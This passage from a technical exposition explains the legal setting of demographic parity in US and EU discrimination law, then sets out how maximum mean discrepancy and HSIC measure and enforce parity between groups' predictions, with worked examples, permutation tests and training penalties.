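This creates a practical problem for methods that use *A*. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting employment test scores, or setting different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex. Quantile mapping within groups is such an adjustment. In 2023, the Supreme Court also ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The separate pass marks in the Pareto theorem would therefore face serious legal obstacles in the United States if the groups were racial.

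Federal policy moved further away from group comparisons in 2026. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the disparate impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional. According to Knappenberger, the office argued that liability should cover only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The office would also require plaintiffs to show "robust causality", meaning that the practice itself, not an outside factor, caused the gap. This causal test concerns the effect of a practice on a group, whereas counterfactual fairness concerns the effect of group membership on a person's prediction.

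Several agencies have changed course:

- The EEOC withdrew its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer defend themselves by citing good-faith reliance on them.
- The EEOC now gives priority to disparate treatment, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action*.
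- The Education Department no longer treats school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports.
- The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

The EEOC also plans to rescind its interpretation of the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, but that the agency had not yet issued one. The change would not affect how other agencies interpret the guidelines.

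These steps change enforcement but not the statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and according to its own regulatory plan, the EEOC can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. Opinions of the Office of Legal Counsel do not bind courts, so employees can still bring disparate impact claims.

### Comparison with European Union law

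EU law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably, because of racial or ethnic origin, than another person is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation. The words "would be" allow the other person to be hypothetical, but the definition does not require working out how the claimant's own life would have gone with a different racial or ethnic origin.

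Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of some ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The rule is lawful if it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The directive sets no numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule, so unequal selection rates alone do not decide a case.

Plečko and Bareinboim report that in some rulings, the European Court of Justice accepted a sufficient loss of accuracy under a fairness constraint as part of the justification for a practice. A lender defending a predictor that violates parity would therefore want to know how much accuracy it would lose by enforcing parity. That loss depends on which outcome the lender predicts and whether the records measure that outcome fairly.

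## How maximum mean discrepancy compares two distributions

An auditor checking demographic parity has a finite list of predictions from each group and must judge whether both lists come from the same distribution, which statisticians call the two-sample problem. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between distributions that we can estimate directly from such lists. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) give the standard account in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, which builds on papers some of them had published since 2006.

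In this section, *x* is a value from the first distribution, *P*, and *y* is a value from the second, *Q*. These values could be predictions, for example. If *P* and *Q* are the same, every function has the same average under both. If they differ, some function has a different average under *P* than under *Q*.

Take the samples {0.5, 0.5} and {0.1, 0.9}. The function *f*(*t*) = *t* averages 0.5 in both, so it doesn't distinguish them. But *f*(*t*) = (*t* − 0.5)² averages 0 in the first sample and 0.16 in the second, which reveals that the second is more spread out. MMD uses whichever function has the largest difference in averages:

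MMD = max<sub>f</sub> (E *f*(*x*) − E *f*(*y*))

The result depends on which functions we allow. If we allowed every function with values between −1 and 1, we could choose one that equals 1 at every observed *x* and −1 at every observed *y*. The averages would then differ by 2 even if both samples came from the same continuous distribution. If we allowed only straight lines, we would detect only a difference in the means. Gretton and colleagues therefore look for a set of functions that is rich enough to detect any difference but restrictive enough to give reliable estimates from limited data.

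The same formula gives other distances when the set of allowed functions changes. Functions whose rises and falls add up to at most 1 give the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, and functions with a slope of at most 1 give a version of the Wasserstein distance. MMD usually refers to the distance given by smooth functions built from a kernel.

### From a kernel to a formula

A kernel is a function that scores how similar two values are. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

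*k*(*x*, *x*′) = exp(−(*x* − *x*′)² / 2*σ*²)

The Gaussian kernel with bandwidth *σ* equals 1 when two values are identical, about 0.61 when they are *σ* apart and about 0.14 when they are 2*σ* apart.

If we fix *z* and let *t* vary, *k*(*z*, *t*) is a smooth bump centred on *z*. We can build other functions by adding bumps with positive or negative weights, as in *f*(*t*) = Σ<sub>i</sub> *c*<sub>i</sub> *k*(*z*<sub>i</sub>, *t*). The squared size of this function is Σ<sub>i,j</sub> *c*<sub>i</sub>*c*<sub>j</sub> *k*(*z*<sub>i</sub>, *z*<sub>j</sub>). MMD uses only functions of size at most 1. This bound keeps the functions smooth, because a function that jumps up and down between nearby points needs large weights of opposite signs, which push its size above 1. Mathematicians call the collection of all functions built this way, whatever their size, together with their limits, a reproducing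 kernel Hilbert space.

The mean embedding of *P* is the function *μ*<sub>P</sub>(*t*) = E *k*(*x*, *t*), the average similarity between *t* and a value *x* drawn from *P*. For a sample, we compute it by centering a bump on each observation and averaging the bumps, which gives something like a smoothed histogram.

With these definitions, we can find the best function in a short calculation. The inner product of two functions, written ⟨*f*, *g*⟩, multiplies weights and similarities as the squared size does, but each product uses one weight from *f* and one from *g*. So ⟨*f*, *f*⟩ is the squared size of *f*.

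1. The inner product of *f* with a bump centred on *x* is *f*(*x*). Averaging over *P* gives E *f*(*x*) = ⟨*f*, *μ*<sub>P</sub>⟩, and likewise for *Q*.
2. The difference in averages is therefore ⟨*f*, *μ*<sub>P</sub> − *μ*<sub>Q</sub>⟩.
3. Among functions of size 1, this is largest when *f* is proportional to *μ*<sub>P</sub> − *μ*<sub>Q</sub>. The maximum is the size of *μ*<sub>P</sub> − *μ*<sub>Q</sub>, so MMD is the distance between the two mean embeddings.
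4. Squaring gives ⟨*μ*<sub>P</sub>, *μ*<sub>P</sub>⟩ + ⟨*μ*<sub>Q</sub>, *μ*<sub>Q</sub>⟩ − 2⟨*μ*<sub>P</sub>, *μ*<sub>Q</sub>⟩. The inner product of two bumps is the similarity of their centres, so

MMD² = E *k*(*x*, *x*′) + E *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 E *k*(*x*, *y*)

where *x*′ and *y*′ are further independent values from *P* and *Q*. MMD² is large when values from the same distribution are much more similar to each other than to values from the other one.

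The function in step 3, *μ*<sub>P</sub> − *μ*<sub>Q</sub>, is the witness function. It shows where the distributions differ, because it is positive where *P* has more values nearby and negative where *Q* does. Gretton and colleagues illustrate this with 20,000 draws from a normal distribution (*P*) and a Laplace distribution (*Q*) with the same mean and variance. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails, so the witness function is negative in the centre and the tails and positive in between.

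### Two estimates from samples

With *m* values from *P* and *n* from *Q*, we can replace each expectation in the formula with an average over the sample:

biased estimate = (1/*m*²) Σ<sub>i,j</sub> *k*(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *x*<sub>j</sub>) + (1/*n*²) Σ<sub>i,j</sub> *k*(*y*<sub>i</sub>, *y*<sub>j</sub>) − (2/*mn*) Σ<sub>i,j</sub> *k*(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *y*<sub>j</sub>)

The first two sums include each observation's comparison with itself. These self-comparisons always have the maximum similarity of 1, so they make the samples look more different than they are. If *P* and *Q* are identical and each sample has *n* values, the biased estimate averages (2/*n*)(1 − E *k*(*x*, *x*′)) instead of zero.

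The unbiased estimate leaves out the self-comparisons and divides the first two sums by *m*(*m* − 1) and *n*(*n* − 1). The table shows both estimates for {0.5, 0.5} and {0.1, 0.9}.

| Estimate | Similarity within first sample | Within second sample | Between samples | MMD² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biased, *σ* = 0.2 | 1 | 0.5002 | 0.1353 | 1.23 |
| Unbiased, *σ* = 0.2 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.1353 | 0.73 |
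| Biased, *σ* = 10 | 1 | 0.998403 | 0.999200 | 0.000002 |
| Unbiased, *σ* = 10 | 1 | 0.996805 | 0.999200 | −0.0016 |

In the first row, 0.5002 is the average of two self-comparisons, each equal to 1, and two comparisons of 0.1 with 0.9, each equal to 0.0003. The result is 1 + 0.5002 − 2 · 0.1353 ≈ 1.23, although the samples have the same mean. The witness function is about 0.865 at 0.5 and −0.365 at both 0.1 and 0.9, so its averages over the two samples also differ by 1.23.

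The biased estimate can't be negative because it is the squared size of a function. The unbiased estimate leaves out the self-comparisons, so it is no longer a squared size and can be negative, as the last row shows. When the distributions are the same, the unbiased estimate averages zero over repeated samples, so negative values must balance the positive ones. A negative value means that the samples provide no sign of a difference.

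### How bandwidth can hide a difference

With *σ* = 10, the kernel has almost the same value for every pair of points in the example, and the biased estimate falls by a factor of more than 600,000. A wide bandwidth hides some differences more than others. When *σ* is much larger than the spread of the data, MMD² is approximately the squared difference in means divided by *σ*². If the means are equal, the main remaining term is ¾ · (difference in variances)² / *σ*⁴. The variances here are 0 and 0.16, which gives the 0.000002 in the table. At the same bandwidth, {0.5, 0.5} and {0.6, 0.6} would give 0.0001, about 50 times as much. MMD with a very wide bandwidth is therefore close to a test of mean parity.

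A very narrow bandwidth is no better, because each value then counts as similar only to itself. If no two observations are equal, the unbiased estimate is close to zero whatever the distributions are.

As a compromise between these extremes, Gretton and colleagues set *σ* to the median distance between pairs of observations in the combined sample, a choice known as the median heuristic. In the example, the six distances are 0, 0.4 four times, and 0.8, so *σ* = 0.4 and the biased estimate is 0.35. The same data can give 1.23, 0.35 or 0.000002, so a reported MMD is hard to interpret without its kernel and bandwidth.

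The median distance reflects the overall spread of the data, which may be much larger than the scale on which the groups differ. Suppose one group's scores are spread evenly over the even numbers from 0 to 98 and the other's over the odd numbers from 1 to 99. The groups have no score in common, but with *σ* set to the median distance of 30, MMD² is only about 0.0002. With *σ* = 0.3 it is about 0.04. Because the bandwidth determines which differences count, it should depend on how people will use the scores. The wider bandwidth is arguably better if one point makes no practical difference, but not if a pass mark or a rounding rule makes single points important.

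Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, describe MMD as suitable for detecting smooth differences between distributions, but say it can miss subtle or localised ones. In their experiments with tests based on several other measures of distance, no test was consistently best.

### Several bandwidths and learned kernels

One way to avoid relying on a single bandwidth is to add up several Gaussian kernels:

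*k*(*x*, *x*′) = *k*<sub>σ₁</sub>(*x*, *x*′) + … + *k*<sub>σ<sub>M</sub></sub>(*x*, *x*′)

Adding kernels with different bandwidths gives an MMD² equal to the sum of their separate MMD² values. In the example, adding the kernels with *σ* = 0.2 and *σ* = 10 still gives 1.23, so the wide kernel no longer hides the difference. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) uses such a sum to make MMD more sensitive to different kinds of discrepancy. When each observation has many features, the sum takes little extra computation, because the distances between observations, usually the slowest part, only have to be calculated once. But each added bandwidth also adds sampling noise, which can obscure a difference that shows up at only one bandwidth.

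Other methods run a test with each kernel and combine the results. Two of these, MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE, need a good set of kernels at the start. *DUAL* (2025) instead adjusts the set to the data. Its kernels can include a neural network *φ* that converts each observation into new features:

*k*(*x*, *y*) = [(1 − *ε*) exp(−‖*φ*(*x*) − *φ*(*y*)‖² / *σ*<sub>φ</sub>²) + *ε*] · exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / *σ*²)

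The first factor compares the features the network extracts, and the second compares the original data. Because of the small weight *ε*, two observations can still count as similar even if the network gives them very different features. Training adjusts the network, the two bandwidths, and *ε*.

This flexibility is useful for complex data. Wei, Jalali and Sutherland (2025) write in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* that a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels works reasonably well for simple, aligned images such as handwritten digits, but would need huge samples to detect a change in what natural photographs depict. For a single predicted score, a few Gaussian bandwidths are probably enough.

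Analysts usually choose the kernel that maximises the ratio of MMD² to the standard deviation of its estimate. Maximising MMD alone would be a mistake, because doubling every similarity doubles MMD² but also doubles the noise in its estimate. They choose the kernel on one part of the data and run the test on the rest, since a kernel tuned to the test data could pick up differences that arose by chance. Splitting the data leaves fewer observations for the test, which makes real differences harder to detect.

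### Characteristic kernels

A kernel is characteristic if MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The simplest kernel that fails this condition is the linear kernel, *k*(*x*, *x*′) = *xx*′. Since *x* and *x*′ are independent, E *xx*′ is the square of the mean of *P*, and the formula becomes

MMD² = (E *x*)² + (E *y*)² − 2(E *x*)(E *y*) = (E *x* − E *y*)²

This version of MMD measures only the difference in means. It is zero for {0.5, 0.5} and {0.1, 0.9}, and stays zero if we collect more data with the same pattern. The polynomial kernel (1 + *xx*′)² also compares the averages of *x*² and *y*², so it detects the difference in this example. But it can't distinguish a normal from a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance.

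Gaussian and Laplace kernels are characteristic, which means that MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The averages of cos(*ωt*) and sin(*ωt*) under a distribution, taken at every frequency *ω*, determine that distribution completely. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (Choi and Kim, 2026) uses the fact that, for kernels that depend only on *x* − *x*′, MMD² is a weighted total of the squared differences between the two distributions' averages. A Gaussian kernel gives every frequency a positive weight, so MMD² can be zero only if the averages match at every frequency.

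For a Gaussian kernel, the weights follow a normal curve with standard deviation 1/*σ*, so a wide bandwidth *σ* gives almost no weight to the fast waves that detect fine detail. With a characteristic kernel, MMD is greater than zero whenever the distributions differ, but it may still be too small to notice.

### The permutation test

Even if the distributions are identical, two samples will rarely have an estimated MMD² of exactly zero. A permutation test shows how large the estimate would typically be by chance:

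1. Calculate MMD² for the two actual groups.
2. Pool all the values and reshuffle the group labels, keeping the group sizes the same.
3. Recalculate MMD² for the reshuffled groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 999.
5. Count how many reshuffled values are at least as large as the actual one, add 1, and divide by 1,000. This is the *p*-value. A common rule is to conclude that the distributions differ if it is 0.05 or less.

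If the groups have the same distribution and the observations are independent, the group labels are arbitrary, so the actual value is no more likely to be among the largest than any reshuffled one. The test therefore gives a false positive at most 5% of the time, whatever the sample size or the shape of the distributions. This limit holds even with the biased estimate, because the reshuffled values include the same self-comparisons. It also holds with the median heuristic, which uses only the pooled values.

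There are six ways to choose which two of the four values in {0.5, 0.5} and {0.1, 0.9} form the first group. Two of them keep the 0.5s together and give the observed biased estimate of 1.23 with *σ* = 0.2. The other four give 0.50. The *p*-value is therefore 2/6, or about 0.33, so these four observations can't establish a difference.

Now suppose the first group has ten scores of 0.5, and the second has five scores of 0.1 and five of 0.9. The biased estimate is still 1.23, but only 2 of the 184,756 possible divisions give a value that large, so the *p*-value is about 0.00001. The same estimate of MMD can therefore be weak or very strong evidence that the distributions differ, depending on the sample size.

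Gretton and colleagues also derived a threshold that needs no reshuffling. For two samples of size *m* and a kernel with values between 0 and 1, a test with a false alarm rate of at most *α* concludes that the distributions differ if the biased estimate of MMD (not squared) reaches

√(2/*m*) · (1 + √(2 log(1/*α*)))

With *m* = 100 and *α* = 0.05, the threshold for MMD is about 0.49, so MMD² has to reach 0.24. If the distributions are the same, the biased estimate of MMD² averages at most 0.02. The threshold is high because it has to be valid for every possible distribution. Most analysts now set the threshold with permutations instead.

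### When a small difference is acceptable

The permutation test checks whether two distributions are exactly equal, but an organisation may only want to know whether the difference is below some tolerance. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* that reshuffling the labels does not give a valid threshold for this question, because two distributions within the tolerance may still differ, and mixing their labels would remove the difference the test should allow. They instead calculate the threshold from the approximately normal distribution of the estimate when the true distance equals the tolerance.

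Setting a tolerance in terms of MMD has another difficulty, which is that pairs of distributions with the same MMD may not be equally easy to tell apart. Zhou, Peng and colleagues constructed pairs in 30 dimensions that all had an MMD² of 0.005. With samples of 50, the *p*-values tended to be smaller when values within each distribution were more similar to one another. They propose dividing MMD² by

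4 − E *k*(*x*, *x*′) − E *k*(*y*, *y*′)

for a kernel with a maximum of 1. The rescaled distance lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for such concentrated distributions. If we treat the two samples in the example as whole distributions, it is 1.23/2.50 ≈ 0.49 with *σ* = 0.2.

### Sampling error and power

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. It depends on the size of the difference relative to the sampling error of the estimate. As the sample size *n* grows, the standard deviation of the unbiased estimate usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* if the two distributions differ, and faster, in proportion to 1/*n*, if they are the same. With enough data, a test with a characteristic kernel therefore detects any fixed difference. Sutherland (2019), in *Unbiased estimators for the variance of MMD estimators*, shows how to estimate the sampling variance without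 bias in about the time it takes to calculate MMD itself.

No two-sample test can guarantee good power against every difference with a fixed amount of data. Gretton and colleagues prove this by drawing *m*² values from a continuous distribution *P* and defining *Q* as the distribution in which each of those values is equally likely. *Q* is very different from *P* because it can produce only finitely many values. But a sample of *m* values from *Q* has a more than 60% chance of containing no repeats, and it then looks exactly like a sample from *P*.

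Guarantees therefore require an assumption about how smooth the difference is. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (English, Fukumizu and Suzuki, 2026) uses the standard result that the smallest difference a test can reliably detect is proportional to *n*<sup>−2s/(4s+d)</sup>. Here *d* is the number of dimensions, and *s* measures how smooth the difference between the two densities is. No test can improve on this rate, and suitably tuned kernel tests achieve it. With *s* = 2, detecting a difference half as large takes about 5 times as much data in one dimension and about 23 times as much in ten. This makes single predicted scores much easier to compare than whole records.

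English and colleagues also propose a new test that creates two noisy mixtures of random pairs of observations from the two samples, one giving more weight to the first sample and the other to the second. If the samples have the same distribution, so do the mixtures. This test achieves the same optimal rate for sufficiently smooth differences. In their experiments, its power matched or exceeded that of leading kernel tests, so although MMD is a strong method for detecting differences, it is not clearly the best method.

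### Groups of unequal size

Sensitive groups often differ greatly in size. In the law school data, white students outnumber African-American students by about 15 to 1. The usual estimates of MMD allow samples of different sizes, but much of the theory for choosing a kernel assumes equal sizes, so some analysts discard data from the larger group.

Wei and colleagues worked out how the unbiased estimate behaves for any combination of sample sizes. The smaller sample generally limits its precision, but extra data from the larger group still help. If the distributions are the same, the standard deviation of the estimate is approximately proportional to 1/*m* + 1/*n*. At a ratio of 15 to 1, using everyone makes it about 47% smaller than cutting the larger group down to the size of the smaller one. Even unlimited data from the larger group could only halve it. (Wei and colleagues describe this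 as a factor of two in the variance, but their formula gives a factor of two in the standard deviation.)

They tested the effect on two photo collections, CIFAR-10 and the much smaller CIFAR-10.1. Both methods learned a kernel from 1,000 CIFAR-10.1 images and between 1,000 and 8,000 CIFAR-10 images. The first method trained on equal-sized batches and tested on equal-sized samples. The second kept the unequal ratio throughout and used the new theory to choose its kernel. The table shows each method's power, averaged over ten rounds of training.

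| CIFAR-10 images per CIFAR-10.1 image | Equal samples | Unequal samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.614 | 0.670 |
| 2 | 0.717 | 0.883 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.983 |
| 8 | 0.821 | 0.999 |

The difference in the first row is within the margin of error, as expected when the samples are already equal. At 8 to 1, the second method missed the difference in about 0.1% of tests, while the first missed it in 18%. The second method had more test data and a better way of choosing the kernel, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

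Some other kernel tests are less suitable for groups of unequal size. *Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis* (2025) ran simulations with 100 observations in one group and 10 in the other, and left out several test statistics, some because they had no theoretical justification for unequal sizes.

### Computational cost

The usual estimates of maximum mean discrepancy compare every pair of observations, so doubling the data quadruples the work. The 21,790 students in Kusner and colleagues' data form about 237 million pairs. A permutation test reshuffles only the group labels, so it can reuse the similarity computed for each pair. Storing these similarities takes about 2 gigabytes, which is manageable for a single audit, but a million people would form 500 billion pairs.

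Gretton and colleagues proposed a cheaper estimate that uses each observation only once. It takes two values from each group, calculates

*k*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) + *k*(*y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub>) − *k*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub>) − *k*(*x*<sub>2</sub>, *y*<sub>1</sub>)

and averages the results over successive sets of four. The cost grows in proportion to the data, and the program needs to store almost nothing. But with 10,000 people in each group, this estimate averages 5,000 such terms, while the full one averages about 50 million. If the distributions are the same, its standard deviation is about 100 times as large. *B-tests* (2013) offers a compromise that divides the data into blocks, makes all the comparisons within each block, and averages the results. Even moderately sized blocks can greatly increase the power.

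Another approach replaces the kernel with a limited number of random waves, called random Fourier features. The program draws *R* frequencies and compares the groups' average cosine and sine at each one, so computing time is proportional to *R* times the number of people. Choi and Kim proved that if *R* stays fixed, the test can barely detect the difference between some pairs of distributions, however much data we collect, because the groups can match at all the chosen frequencies. If *R* grows with the sample size, even very slowly, the test eventually detects any fixed difference. For sufficiently smooth distributions, the test can match the best possible detection rate in less than quadratic time.

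The amount of computation matters more when an algorithm uses MMD during training, because it has to recalculate the estimate at every step. In practice, it calculates the estimate on small batches of data. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* notes that larger batches give more accurate estimates but need more memory and time.

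## Measuring and enforcing demographic parity with MMD

An auditor can check demographic parity by computing the MMD between a model's predictions for one group and its predictions for another. A designer can also add this MMD to the training objective, so that training makes the two distributions of predictions more similar.

### An audit step by step

Suppose a school wants to know whether its grade predictor satisfies parity between men and women.

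1. Collect predictions by group. They should be for people who resemble future applicants and whose records played no part in training. Each person should appear only once, because the permutation test assumes independent observations.
2. Choose the output to compare. This can be the yes/no decision, the score or, if the score is a probability *p*, its logit, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).
3. Fix the kernel and its bandwidth before comparing the groups.
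4. Estimate MMD, preferably without bias, and run a permutation test.
5. Report the estimate with its kernel, bandwidth, *p*-value and group sizes. Next to it, report the rate gap, which is the difference between the groups' shares of positive decisions.

Logits stretch differences between probabilities near 0 and 1. As logits, 0.98 and 0.99 are 0.70 apart, while 0.50 and 0.51 are 0.04 apart. Logits therefore suit decisions that depend on very small or very large risks.

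Step 3 prevents auditors from biasing the result, even unintentionally, through their choice of bandwidth. An auditor who tries twenty bandwidths can hide a real difference by reporting only the least significant result, or raise a false alarm by reporting only the most significant one.

The rate gap is worth reporting because people understand it, but *Fairness Through Matching* (2025) points out that it depends on a single threshold. In the earlier example of two groups with mean 55 and standard deviations of 10 and 5, the gap is zero at a pass mark of 55 but almost 14 percentage points at 65. The MMD between the scores doesn't depend on the pass mark, and is about 0.25 with *σ* = 10.

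### Yes/no decisions

If the auditor sees only yes/no decisions, MMD gives no information beyond the rate gap. Let *p* and *q* be the shares of positive decisions in the two groups, and let *c* = *k*(0, 1) be the similarity between a no and a yes, where identical decisions have similarity 1.

1. Two people from the first group receive different decisions with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so their average similarity is 1 − 2(1 − *c*)*p*(1 − *p*).
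2. In the second group, it is 1 − 2(1 − *c*)*q*(1 − *q*).
3. One person from each group receive different decisions with probability *p* + *q* − 2*pq*, so the average similarity between groups is 1 − (1 − *c*)(*p* + *q* − 2*pq*).
4. Adding the first two averages and subtracting twice the third leaves 2(1 − *c*)(*p*² + *q*² − 2*pq*), so

MMD² = 2(1 − *k*(0, 1)) · (*p* − *q*)²

With a Gaussian kernel and *σ* = 1, *k*(0, 1) is about 0.61. A rate gap of 0.2 then gives an MMD² of about 0.031 and an MMD of about 0.18. The same gap gives an MMD of 0.28 with *σ* = 0.2 and 0.02 with *σ* = 10.

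The biased estimate follows the same formula, with the observed rates in place of *p* and *q*, so a permutation test on it gives the same *p*-value as one on the size of the rate gap. The median heuristic also fails for binary decisions. Unless the decisions split almost exactly evenly, more than half of all pairs of people receive the same decision, so the median distance is zero. MMD adds information beyond the rate gap only when the output can take more than two values.

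### Several groups and small groups

With five groups there are ten pairs to compare. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) defines the violation of parity as the largest disparity between any two groups. *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) instead compares each group with the whole population and adds up the results, which takes only five comparisons. The maximum is better for an audit because a sum can hide one badly treated group among several well-treated ones.

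Testing ten pairs separately at the 5% level could produce a false alarm up to half the time. To avoid this, the auditor can shuffle the labels across all five groups and record the largest pairwise MMD from each shuffle. The largest actual MMD is then significant at the 5% level if it exceeds at least 95% of these maxima.

MMD estimates are less reliable for small groups. Suppose every group's scores have the same normal distribution with standard deviation 10, so the true MMD is zero, and the kernel has *σ* = 10. The biased estimate of MMD² still averages 0.021 between a group of 20 people and one of 2,000, which corresponds to an MMD of about 0.15. Between two groups of 2,000 it averages 0.0004. Ranking pairs by the biased estimate would therefore tend to single out the smallest groups. The unbiased estimate corrects this bias but is still noisy, so the auditor may have to collect extra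 records from small groups. Combining attributes, such as sex and age, makes the problem worse because it divides people into smaller groups.

### Continuous attributes and HSIC

If the sensitive attribute is age or income, almost everyone may have a different value. Sorting people into bands allows the usual comparison but misses differences within each band. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) avoids the bands by checking whether people with similar attributes receive similar predictions.

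HSIC is the squared MMD between the actual joint distribution of (*Ŷ*, *A*) and a distribution in which *Ŷ* and *A* have the same marginal distributions but are independent. The kernel for pairs is the product of a kernel on predictions and a kernel on attributes. With Gaussian kernels, HSIC is zero only if *Ŷ* is independent of *A*, which is demographic parity.

Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FairSplit*, use the standard estimate for *n* people:

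1. Make a table of the similarities between every two predictions, and another for the attributes.
2. Centre each table. From every entry, subtract the averages of its row and column, then add the average of the whole table.
3. Multiply matching entries of the two tables, add up the products and divide by (*n* − 1)².

A permutation test works here too, by shuffling the attribute values among people.

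With two groups, HSIC contains the same information as MMD but depends on group sizes. If *p*<sub>0</sub> and *p*<sub>1</sub> are the groups' shares of the population, and the attribute similarity is 1 within a group and 0 between groups, then

HSIC = 2*p*<sub>0</sub>²*p*<sub>1</sub>² · MMD²

For groups of equal size, HSIC is MMD²/8. If one group makes up only 5% of the population, the same MMD gives an HSIC about 28 times smaller. HSIC can therefore be low even when the disparity for a small minority is large. Shkabrii and colleagues prove a bound with the same weakness. The difference between groups' average outputs is at most a multiple of √HSIC, and that multiple grows as the smallest group shrinks.

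The choice of kernel matters as much for HSIC as for MMD. *Fair Kernel Learning* (2017) used HSIC as a penalty in linear regression, in a form that detects only correlation, so it would miss a predictor that favours the young and the old equally over the middle-aged. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) describes a normalised HSIC penalty that is less sensitive to the kernel's parameters.

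Full independence may also be more than a designer wants. Petrulionyte and colleagues object that penalties such as HSIC can reduce accuracy even when the average predictions are already equal. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) nevertheless favors full independence for regression. HSIC has a computational advantage over smoothing predictions on a grid of attribute values, because it needs only the similarities between people. Petrulionyte and colleagues calculated that a grid with 18 values for each of their ten demographic percentages would require 3.57 trillion points.

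### Adding MMD to the training objective

A designer who wants parity can train the predictor to minimise

average prediction error + *λ* · MMD²(predictions in group 0, predictions in group 1)

The weight *λ* sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for parity. Because the kernel is smooth, the training algorithm can calculate how a small change to the predictor would affect MMD. It then moves each group's predictions towards scores that are more common in the other group. The penalty has to use scores or logits, since a yes/no decision doesn't respond to small changes in the predictor. Training requires group labels, but the finished predictor doesn't need *A* as an input.

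No choice of *λ* avoids the conflict between parity and accuracy when the two groups' outcome rates differ. Shkabrii and colleagues cite a result showing that the groups' error rates add up to at least the difference in their outcome rates minus the rate gap. In the earlier loan example, the error rates add up to at least 20% under exact parity.

Most training algorithms process a small batch of records at a time, so the penalty is estimated from each batch. The unbiased estimate is noisy but correct on average. The biased estimate is too high on average, and training can reduce the excess by making predictions within each group more alike, which lowers accuracy without bringing the groups closer together. This effect gets smaller as batches grow.

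A random batch may contain few members of a small group. If a group makes up 5% of the data, a batch of 64 contains about three of its members on average, and about 4% of batches contain none. *MIFair* (2026), which uses a penalty based on mutual information instead of MMD, likewise requires large batches with representative samples from every subgroup. The designer can ensure this by drawing a fixed number of people from each group for each batch.

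Keeping the number of people from each group the same in every batch also prevents a predictor from satisfying parity in each batch but not overall. Suppose one batch has eight people from group 0 and two from group 1, and the next has two and eight. A predictor that approves everyone in the first batch and nobody in the second satisfies parity in each batch, yet it approves 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 overall. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) derives conditions under which fairness in every batch implies fairness overall. It also warns that strict constraints on small batches can restrict the predictor too much, even if group proportions are constant.

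### Penalties on internal representations

A neural network converts a person's record into a list of numbers, called a representation, and predicts from that. If the representation has the same distribution in both groups, every predictor that uses only the representation satisfies parity. One organisation could therefore produce a fair representation for others to use in their predictions.

The Variational Fair Autoencoder of 2015 is an early example. One network compresses a record into a representation, and another reconstructs the record from the representation and the group label. Since the second network receives the label separately, the representation doesn't have to contain it. But the representation can still contain group information when the outcome is correlated with the group, so Louizos and colleagues added an MMD penalty on it. They approximated MMD with 500 random Fourier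 features to save time, and tested the method on datasets of 1,000 to 147,473 people. The more recent *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* trains a similar network with an MMD penalty of weight 10 and batches of 64.

The guarantee for later predictors requires the representation to have identical distributions in both groups, and a small MMD is not enough. Suppose the representation is a single number, 0 for everyone in group 0 and 0.01 for everyone in group 1. With *σ* = 1, MMD² is only 0.0001, but a later layer can multiply the number by 100 to recover everyone's group.

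Deka and Sutherland (2022), in *MMD-B-Fair*, use a range of bandwidths to detect group differences at scales a single kernel would miss. They minimise the estimated power of an MMD test to tell the sensitive groups apart, rather than MMD itself, while keeping the representation useful for predicting the outcome. They can roughly estimate the power of a test on 2,000 people from a batch of 32. A more flexible predictor may still find differences that the kernels missed. Shkabrii and colleagues penalised HSIC on part of a representation and found that a non-linear classifier could still recover the sensitive attribute from that part.

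### Penalties on outputs

Penalising the outputs directly is simpler when the designer cares about only one predictor. Prost, Qian and colleagues at Google did this with a framework called MinDiff in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching* (2019). They studied systems that flag people or content for an unwelcome decision, such as removing a comment. Their penalty compares the groups' outputs only on cases that should not be flagged, so it targets the gap in false positive rates. Applying it to all cases would target demographic parity.

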